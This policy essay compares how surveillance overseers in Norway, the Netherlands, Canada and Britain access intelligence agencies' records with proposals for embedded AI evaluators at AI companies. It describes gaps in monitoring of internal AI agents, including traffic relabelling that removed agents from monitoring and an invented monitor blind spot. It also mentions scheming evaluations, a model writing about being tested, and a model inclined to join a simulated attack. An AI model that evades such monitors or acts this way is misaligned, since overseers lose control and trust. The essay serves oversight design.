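A search can also cover every record instead of a sample. PST must review certain personal records after five years to decide whether it still needs them. During an inspection in May 2025, PST showed the committee a function that listed every overdue record, more than 6,500 in total. PST cut the backlog to 2,000 by August and cleared it by December. But such a list can miss records if the program that produces it is faulty. Since 2017, PST had used another program to flag the records of people who had died, and in 2025 the committee learned that a fault had caused it to miss some of them.

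Overseers can sometimes check an agency's account against the raw evidence without searching its systems. The committee regularly asks PST for court decisions on hidden cameras and for images showing the area each camera covers. One camera covered a social meeting place that PST had not mentioned to the court, so the court could not judge whether filming it was justified.

### The email subject lines

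The committee had direct access but still faced a more technical problem. Norway's intelligence service copies communications that cross the country's border through fibre-optic cables. It may store metadata in bulk for up to 18 months, but it may store content only for targets that a court has approved. The service had been storing email subject lines in bulk, although both it and the committee regard them as content.

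In December 2024, the committee asked how the service made sure that its metadata store held only metadata. In January 2025, the service identified the subject lines as a possible problem and switched off one of the modules that stored them. It found two more such modules in April but didn't stop the storage completely until around the start of September. The service says its own internal control discovered the problem, though the committee's question may have prompted it to look.

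The committee had workstations throughout, but it had trouble judging what the system stored. The service's list of metadata types was very long, lacked detail and changed regularly without adequate documentation. Parts of the system also ran on purchased software not designed for the service's legal limits. The committee had asked the service to build functions to make oversight easier, as the law requires, but these were still under development in 2025.

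The service deleted the data in mid-September without first counting the subject lines it had stored. It says it never used them for intelligence, but no one can now establish the size of the breach. An overseer therefore needs a way to preserve evidence as well as the right to search for it.

### What the Norwegian public can read

The committee's reports to parliament must be unclassified. Each service receives the passages about itself in advance, so that it can identify secrets and correct mistakes. The service's decision on what is classified binds the committee. The committee then decides how much of its unclassified material to publish. It must notify parliament if it thinks parliament should see something secret.

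A service could use its control over classification to keep an embarrassing finding out of the report. Similarly, when the committee answers a complaint about surveillance, it may tell the complainant only whether there were valid grounds for criticism, unless the service or its ministry allows more. In a 2025 case, the committee proposed that PST give a complainant a fuller explanation, but PST did not.

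### The Dutch review committee

In the Netherlands, the review committee CTIVD checks whether the civilian intelligence service, AIVD, and its military counterpart, MIVD, obey the law. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, the committee has direct access to all their relevant information and systems. The agencies' employees must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. The report lists only private homes as places the committee needs permission to enter, and it mentions no closed category like Norway's.

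CTIVD's staff often search the agencies' systems for policies, recorded communications and other documents, then ask employees to explain the documents they find. They need both the documents and the employees' explanations. In report no. 81, CTIVD found that AIVD had unlawfully shared personal data orally with the national counter-terrorism coordinator's office and had recorded this only four years later. Before then, a thorough search of the files might have found no trace of it.

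Dutch law requires CTIVD to publish its findings and conclusions unless they contain state secrets. The agencies say which parts of a draft they consider secret, and the minister can comment before CTIVD adopts the report. Secret findings go in confidence to the ministers and to a small parliamentary committee. Report no. 81, for example, has a public text and a secret annex. Report no. 80, on AIVD's conduct towards a man named Nissi, is entirely secret. CTIVD gave the findings to the parliamentary committee, which had requested the investigation, and explained them in person. The public learned only that the report existed and what it was about.

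CTIVD publishes the ministers' response together with its report. The AIVD and MIVD's *Bijlage bij Beleidsreactie met stand van zaken aanbevelingen* (2025) answers each recommendation from reports nos. 81 and 82. It accepts the first, on sharing information during security vetting, and says a policy had already been in place since April 2024. CTIVD later asks what the agencies have done about the recommendations they accepted, and investigates further if the answer is unclear.

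The response to report no. 84, on bulk datasets, shows the limits of this procedure. According to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), CTIVD found that too many people had access to too much data, and that the agencies kept data too long and used it for purposes the law didn't allow. The campaign group added that this was not the first time. In *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*, the ministers accepted most of CTIVD's 13 recommendations wholly or partly, but refused to create a framework for judging bulk datasets in combination. They had to defend the refusal in public, but the recommendation did not bind them.

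### The Dutch bill of 2026

In August 2026, the Dutch government published a draft law that would give the agencies wider powers and merge CTIVD with TIB, the body that reviews the use of intrusive powers in advance. The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, promised that oversight would be "robust", according to Nieuws.nl's *Yeşilgöz* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Zorgen in Kamer over toezicht AIVD en MIVD-wet* (2026) reports that Barbara Kathmann, a member of parliament, told ministers that oversight would shrink.

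Both existing overseers called the bill unbalanced. CTIVD (2026) welcomed the bill's provisions on internal compliance and audit, but said it offered too few guarantees that the merged body would be independent and have enough powers and resources. The overseers also objected to the merged body's planned budget and staff, according to Dagblad010's *Forse kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026).

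*De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet* (Hubert, 2026) is much harsher. Hubert calculates that the merged body would have 30% fewer members than the two committees have now. By his reading, it could stop only unimportant operations, and it would have to judge each request for permission only on the papers the agency had just supplied, without using what it knew about earlier breaches. He calls this a first analysis of more than 400 pages and expects to correct it. If he is right about the earlier breaches, the overseer could find a repeated fault in an agency's systems and then have to ignore it when the same agency asked for new powers. The British Commissioner, by contrast, took MI5's mishandling of data into account when MI5 applied for new warrants.

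### Canada's right to information

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews national security work across the government, and its founding Act gives it "timely access to any information". The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, acknowledges in *External oversight and review* that NSIRA may see any information it needs.

An agency can satisfy a right to information by having its own staff find the documents, but the overseer then can't easily tell whether they searched well. An earlier overseer, the CSE Commissioner, had the express power "to examine any records or systems", according to the Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

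In a hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) had repeatedly reported that it lacked the information to establish whether the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) was acting lawfully. The public therefore lacked the independent assurance that NSIRA exists to provide, though this doesn't mean that CSE broke the law. In another hearing on the same site, a member of parliament cited NSIRA's warnings about a culture of "resisting and impeding" its reviews, but didn't say which agencies the warnings concerned.

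NSIRA has used a compromise called "proxy access" at the defence department, in which a departmental official acts as an intermediary between the reviewers and the system. NSIRA presents this as part of a "trust but verify" approach. The review that used proxy access found that a military counter-intelligence unit's investigative practices on IT systems had too little legal oversight, and recommended that the department suspend them until it had established a reasonable legal authority. Reviewers can therefore reach a severe finding through proxy access. But the intermediary learns what the reviewers are looking for, which the Norwegian committee can keep secret.

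NSIRA has also tried to get more technical evidence from CSE. NSIRA's *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific Communications Security Establishment (CSE) Activity* (2025) announced a new, short type of review that applies independent technical analysis to one activity. These reviews became a permanent programme in February 2026, and NSIRA published one that September, more than six months after submitting it. The programme will have to compete for staff. NSIRA planned for 85 posts in 2026–27 and expects spending cuts to eliminate about 12 by 2028–29.

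### Published statements on cooperation

NSIRA's reports include "Review Statements" that describe its access and how well the agencies cooperated. One appears in its review of how federal institutions shared national security information in 2023. That review covered several institutions, including CSE, the police and the border agency, so differences in their cooperation are easier to notice.

Such a statement gives an agency a reason to answer promptly, since the public may hear about delays. It also helps readers judge the findings. If NSIRA reports no breaches at an agency that answered late and incompletely, readers should be less reassured than if the agency had opened its files. An overseer should give separate ratings for promptness, completeness and the chance to verify answers, because a single grade could mislead. An agency might answer every request within a day and still offer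 no way to check its answers.

### Benefits and costs of direct access

Direct access reduces the agency's influence over what the overseer sees. Suppose an overseer asks for all intercepted calls between suspects and their lawyers. The agency's staff search for records labelled "lawyer" and find 60, but analysts forgot to label another 40. The overseer receives an incomplete answer even though nobody has lied. With direct access, the overseer could search for the phone numbers of law firms and find the rest.

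The overseer can also check without warning, so staff cannot tidy the files first, unlike FBI offices, which could do so before announced reviews. When an employee reports a concern, the overseer can search secretly to look into it without alerting the employee's managers.

The same secrecy creates a security risk. Intelligence agencies normally divide up their information so that one disloyal employee can't take everything. An overseer who can search across these divisions is an attractive target for a foreign spy, and a service may have more trouble detecting misuse if it doesn't know what the overseer searched for. Norway requires the committee's members and secretariat to hold the highest security clearance. Under the Oversight Act, the committee also must not seek more classified information than its work requires.

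Regular access also brings the overseer closer to the agency. CTIVD has put increasing effort into dialogue with the services so that it can raise risks early, and it helps train their new staff. This may prevent breaches, but an overseer who heard about a plan and didn't object may find it awkward to condemn the plan later. An agency can also use the overseer's presence to defend itself. In his reply to the criticism over subject lines, the head of the Norwegian Intelligence Service wrote that the committee had been able to follow the case "more or less in real time", and presented this as evidence that oversight was working. METR's staff, who have employee-like access at Anthropic, face similar pressures but have no legal right to keep that access.

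Norway limits this closeness by barring former employees of the services from the committee and capping membership at eight years. The rules do not stop members from moving into government. In February 2025, the committee's chair, Astri Aas-Hansen, left to become minister of justice, with responsibility for PST.

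## Which surveillance-oversight arrangements could work for AI audits

AI researchers have proposed giving auditors some of the powers that surveillance overseers hold, though they mostly cite other industries as precedents. Charnock and colleagues point to nuclear power, where American regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and to meat production, where nobody may slaughter an animal for food unless a federal inspector is present. Surveillance is a closer match in one respect, because its overseers regularly report to the public on material that would be dangerous to publish.

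### What AI audit proposals ask for

Charnock and colleagues organise their proposal for embedded assessments around seven questions:

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the aims their developer intended |
| How should they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as the developer's own risk assessors |
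| How long should they stay? | Continuously |
| When should they look more closely? | After a serious incident or a major change |
| What should both sides agree beforehand? | Access, handling of secrets, independence, and protection from lawsuits |
| What should the public learn? | A detailed report at least every three months, and the developer's response |
| Who should hear of a serious problem? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

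Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay because a visit near a model's release can miss how a problem developed. For example, while OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues would eventually let evaluators report unresolved dangers to a government body as well, but they doubt that companies will readily agree to this while assessments are voluntary.

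In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator starts from the developer's safety claims and tries to verify or falsify them. Apollo's work at OpenAI tests four such claims about whether models subvert human control. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026), a developer must be able to make all four confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) adds six claims about monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect a rogue deployment, and can be trusted.

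More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions: independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access similar to senior staff's. Some of its details go beyond Charnock and colleagues' proposal. It says that each company should host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, that evaluators should be able to speak to the board without management filtering what they say, and that their funding should continue even if their report is unflattering.

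Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels for frontier AI generally, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want every audit conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when any of them stops being true. If an auditor found in March that a monitor covered all agent sessions, the finding would expire when the company introduced a new agent tool in April.

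### A legal duty to supply records

An evaluator working under contract has to negotiate for records that a British inspector can demand. Contracts can narrow this gap. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant every relevant request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they give the evaluator that reason. But if a developer breaks such an agreement, the evaluator can only complain, sue or leave, and may never get the record.

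A statute could compel the company to give evaluators the information they need. The American dispute over "all records" suggests that the law should expressly override other secrecy rules, and the British Foreign Office's ten-month refusal suggests that it should set a deadline and a penalty. Legislators may hesitate to give a private evaluator this power, but they could give it to a public authority that appoints evaluators, as the EU's AI Act already does. The European Commission's AI Office is also interested in deeper access, and the Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

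The main weakness is that an evaluator may not know which records exist. British inspectors had a right to MI5's records for years without learning how it stored its data. An AI law should therefore require the company to first supply a list of its models, agent tools, monitors and logs, and treat knowingly leaving anything off it as a breach.

### Direct access to systems

Even a complete answer to an evaluator's request can be misleading. At Anthropic, METR found that one monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and took it out of monitoring altogether. An evaluator who asked for all the monitoring records would have received none from the relabelled agents. With direct system access, the evaluator could count every agent session and compare the total with the number monitored.

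Contracts can provide this access, as Anthropic's contract with METR does. A statute would matter most after a critical report, when a company might prefer not to renew the contract. It could also allow unannounced checks, which inspectors of food, drugs and nuclear material already make. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may need time to vet evaluators and prepare their equipment. The developer could do this once a year for a pool of evaluators, who might then arrive on any day.

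Norway's arrangement would be harder to copy in full, because its overseers don't tell the services what they search for. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging evaluators' activity to detect misuse, which is sensible when a stolen account could expose a model's weights. But if the audited team can read those logs, it can work out what the evaluator suspects. The company's security staff could keep the logs if they agree to check them only for misuse and to tell nobody else what the evaluator looked at. If the evaluator doesn't trust the company to keep that agreement, an outside authority could hold the logs.

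The contract should also forbid the company from deleting relevant data during an investigation. Norway's intelligence service deleted email subject lines that its overseers could not recover through direct access.

### A confidential version for an authority

No public authority is known to have the full text of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, and a UK parliamentary committee has had to ask for it. An official given a confidential version could check whether the redactions were fair and act on evidence that the public can't see.

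A company could agree by contract to send an authority the full report. Charnock and colleagues discuss sending a "largely unredacted" report to government in particularly serious cases, with the threshold and the recipient agreed in advance. But a routine copy is better than one that an evaluator sends only in an emergency, because the authority can compare it with earlier reports and sending it does not imply that the company has done anything wrong.

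Once the copy is in government hands, only legislation, not a contract, can exempt it from freedom of information requests or limit its use in lawsuits. A company without those protections has a fair reason to refuse. A statute would also bind the companies that had declined to take part.

However, the recipient may ignore or misuse the report. A government that wants its own country's companies to beat foreign competitors may prefer not to hear that they should slow down, and an intelligence agency might use details of a model's hacking abilities for its own operations. The law should name one civilian office to receive the report, restrict what it may do with it, and require it to reply to the evaluator in writing. Companies that operate in many countries will also resist sending the full text to every government. One government could hold it and let officials from others read it there.

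### Closed grounds for redaction

Companies have redacted evaluators' reports on grounds as wide as "non-public information". A closed list would limit redactions to the grounds it names, but those grounds can still be too broad. The British Prime Minister, for example, can exclude anything "contrary to the public interest". The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, and would limit the time for redaction. But a company could still describe most facts about its training as intellectual property.

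A short clause could set narrower limits:

1. The company may remove text from the public version only if publication would help someone defeat a safeguard still in use, give a competitor a technical detail it could use to build a model, identify a person or customer, or disclose legal advice.
2. The company may not remove a conclusion, a measurement of whether it kept a published promise, or the fact that it refused access.
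3. Within 14 days of receiving the draft, the company must give the ground for each removal, explain how publication would cause the harm, and offer replacement wording.
4. The evaluator marks each removal where it occurs and states whether it affects a conclusion.
5. The authority receives the full text at the same time as the company and settles disputes within 14 days.

Suppose an evaluator makes the following finding at an invented company, Larkfield: "The monitor read 91% of internal agent sessions in March, although Larkfield's framework promises 99%. It missed sessions from the build tool, which sets the field 'origin' to 'batch'. The unmonitored agents were running experiments for the next model on 12,000 chips. An engineer, Dana Reed, had reported the gap in January." Larkfield asks for five removals:

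| Text | Larkfield's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91% and 99% | Commercially sensitive | Stays, because it measures a published promise |
| The field and its value | Would help agents or staff evade the monitor | Goes, until Larkfield fixes the monitor |
| 12,000 chips | Would help competitors plan their own research | Becomes "a large number of chips" |
| Dana Reed | Identifies a person | Becomes "an engineer" |
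| The warning in January | Legal advice | Stays, because the engineer was reporting a fault |

Readers still learn that Larkfield broke its promise and had two months' warning. In its redaction statement, the evaluator might write: "The removals do not affect our finding that Larkfield failed to follow its framework, but the number of chips affects how serious we think the failure was."

A contract could contain the first four parts. The fifth needs a statute, or at least an authority willing to take on the work, unless the parties name an arbitrator.

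This clause would not have made Anthropic publish everything it removed from METR's November assessment. Much of that evidence might well have helped competitors, so the second ground would have covered it. Anthropic would have had to explain how the ground applied to each removal, and an official could have disagreed. If the explanations themselves contained secrets, the public would see only which ground the company used.

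Evaluators sometimes need to withhold some of their own text too. UK AISI mentions "data contamination", which happens when a published test ends up in a later model's training data and is no longer a fair test. The evaluator should mark these omissions the same way as the company's.

### A duty to report errors

British agencies must tell the Commissioner about their errors, even minor ones. State AI laws require reports only of incidents above a high threshold, which the attack on Hugging Face did not reach. A wider duty would cover near misses, such as when an agent accesses a system without permission but does no damage.

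A contract can require a company to report these events to its evaluator. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers notify evaluators of events that might justify a new review, including the failure of a safety control. Requiring every company to report to a public authority would take a statute. The duty should define events by what happened rather than by the harm they caused, because a company may have a strong incentive to judge an incident harmless.

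Companies may fail to notice errors or decide not to report them. Evaluators could check this by secretly planting some themselves. Suppose an evaluator starts 20 harmless agent sessions that break the company's rules, and the company reports 14 of them, or 70%. If it reported 140 real incidents over the same period, the true number may be about 140 ÷ 0.7 = 200. With only 20 planted sessions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 160 to 290. The estimate is also only valid if real incidents are as easy to notice as the planted ones, so the evaluator should vary how well the planted sessions are hidden.

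As with MI5's figures, a high count can be a sign of careful checking, because a company with good monitors would report more incidents than one that hardly looks. Published figures should therefore come with the amount of agent activity and the share the company monitored. A company that reports an error promptly should be penalised less than one that hides it, or not at all.

### Protected disclosure by staff

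People who bring concerns to AI evaluators need protection similar to what British law gives people who inform the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. At OpenAI, for example, staff can't take a concern to the evaluator Apollo Research without the company knowing.

A company could promise in its contract with the evaluator that staff may speak privately and that it will not punish them for it. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". But employees aren't parties to the contract and might not be able to enforce it. They would be safer with a statute that overrides their confidentiality agreements, forbids retaliation and names evaluators among the people they may tell. It should also protect staff who turn out to be mistaken, if they had reasonable grounds.

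Charnock and colleagues want similar protection for evaluators, so that neither the developer nor their own organisation can punish them for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Evaluators may need this protection if their managers soften a report to keep a client.

People can use protected channels to pass on stolen secrets or pursue personal grudges, as well as to raise safety concerns. The law should therefore protect disclosures to named recipients, who would have to keep the information secure, while leaks to competitors should remain punishable. Staff may also seldom use these channels, as in Britain.

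### A technical advisory panel

An official who receives a confidential AI report may lack the technical knowledge to judge it. For example, if a company claims that publishing a training measurement would help its rivals, the official needs advice from someone who knows how companies train models. Britain's Technology Advisory Panel and the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act are possible templates for providing such advice.

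Evaluators and companies could set up a panel by contract, which could help with disputes over methods. An authority's panel needs a statutory basis so that its members can read secret reports and company lawyers can't challenge their right to do so. That panel should only advise, leaving the authority responsible for its decisions.

Most people with the right knowledge have worked for AI companies or hope to. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the checks in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and let evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The same gaps would damage a panel. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties would be impractical because too few experts would remain. A workable rule would require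 members to publish their past ties, sell their shares, sit out cases about former employers, and wait a year or two before joining a company whose reports they have read. Brundage and colleagues want such a waiting period for auditors moving to or from the companies they audit.

### Published ratings of cooperation

AI evaluators can often describe the limits of their own access, but readers can't easily compare how much access different companies give. Published ratings would make that comparison easier. They could build on the statements about cooperation made by Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA).

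Speed, completeness and the chance to verify answers need separate figures, as they do for agencies. Suppose one company answers all 40 requests within two days but lets the evaluator verify only 10 of the answers. Another takes nine days and refuses 6 of its 40 requests, but lets the evaluator verify all 34 answers. The first company does better on speed and refusals, but the second gives the evaluator far more evidence.

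A contract can allow an evaluator to publish such figures, and the terms at OpenAI already let Transluce report what OpenAI refused. But an evaluator who hopes to return may give generous ratings. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the use of future access to influence current evaluations, and a rating would give a company one more thing to bargain over. Ratings would be more credible if they came from a public authority that collected the same figures from every evaluator.

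A company could also improve its rating by agreeing to a narrow assessment and answering every easy question in it. The authority should therefore publish the scope beside the rating, and count a refusal to widen the scope as a refused request.

### Public agencies and private competitors

Intelligence agencies belong to the state, which can order them to open their files, whereas AI companies are private and compete with each other. A developer could lose a lead worth billions if an evaluator revealed how it trains its models, but no rival of MI5 profits when an overseer learns how it stores data. A company can also move some of its work to another country.

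Private ownership alone is a weak reason to reject these powers, since bank supervisors and drug inspectors already examine private companies under statute and read secrets that rivals would like to have. The risk from competition is real. It justifies restricting evaluators who work for several rivals and letting companies claim some redactions that a public agency could not, but it doesn't justify withholding the full text from an authority that doesn't sell models.

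### Legality and missing standards

Surveillance overseers can check whether an agency had a warrant and stayed within it, but AI auditors have no settled test of whether a model is safe. Cotra points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

Surveillance oversight and AI auditing differ less than they seem to. The American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged whether the bulk collection of phone records had been useful as well as whether it was legal. Many AI audit questions are factual, such as whether a company monitored the share of sessions it promised. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the government on telecommunications and technology policy, considers transparency about an audit's scope and methods "all the more important" when benchmarks vary. An auditor without a common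 standard can still report what was tested and how.

The objection does hold when the auditor has to judge whether a model is aligned or whether its risk is acceptable, because none of the eight arrangements provides a method for making that judgment. They could provide evidence for developing one, but until it exists, an official with the full report may be as uncertain as the evaluator who wrote it.

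Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. An evaluator can have full access to a company's offices and systems and still run a test that shows nothing. Charnock and colleagues describe a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus". Anthropic's automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment in it, but it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator with full access to those test results would not have found the problem in them.

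Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends two questions from scientific reading groups: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does the measurement support? Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 randomly chosen agent sessions out of a million and finds no sabotage. If the evaluator would recognise every case, the result supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of sessions involved sabotage, so there could still be almost 3,000 cases. The result doesn't support the third of Apollo's four claims, that sabotage never happened. A law that grants access should therefore also require evaluators to publish, for each conclusion, what they measured and how large a problem they could have missed.

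### Secrecy that protects the overseer

Confidential reports can hide an overseer's failures as well as legitimate secrets. If an authority learns from such a report that a model is dangerous but doesn't act, the public may never find out. Outsiders learned what the British Commissioner's office had left out of its report on Agent X only because of a journalist and a court case.

Several small rules would limit the damage from keeping part of an audit report secret. The authority could publish the date it received each report, the number of redactions it rejected and the date by which it must respond. A legislative committee could read the full text in confidence. The evaluator should also keep the right to publish its own conclusions, so that the authority can't suppress them. These rules don't remove the problem, because the public has to trust each additional person who reads the secret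 version. Publishing the evidence is a better check than any of these rules when it can be done safely.

### The shortage of evaluators

Very few people can audit AI systems. METR has six staff inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) warns that AI capabilities are growing rapidly and that the capacity to check them is not keeping up. Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre, wants public, standardised testing tools to close the gap.

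Shared tools would save evaluators from building every test from scratch, and AI agents can read far more logs than people can. However, people still have to check the agents' work, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Training and accreditation, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, will take time. Rotation makes the shortage of evaluators worse, because each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. Where a group can't rotate its staff, Charnock and colleagues suggest that other members of the group, who don't work inside the company, could periodically review the findings.

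For now, this objection rules out continuous assessment by several independent groups at every large developer. It should also influence which arrangements come first. A confidential copy, a redaction statement and protection for staff who speak up need few additional evaluators. Direct system access needs many more, and a company could grant extensive access knowing that nobody has time to use it.
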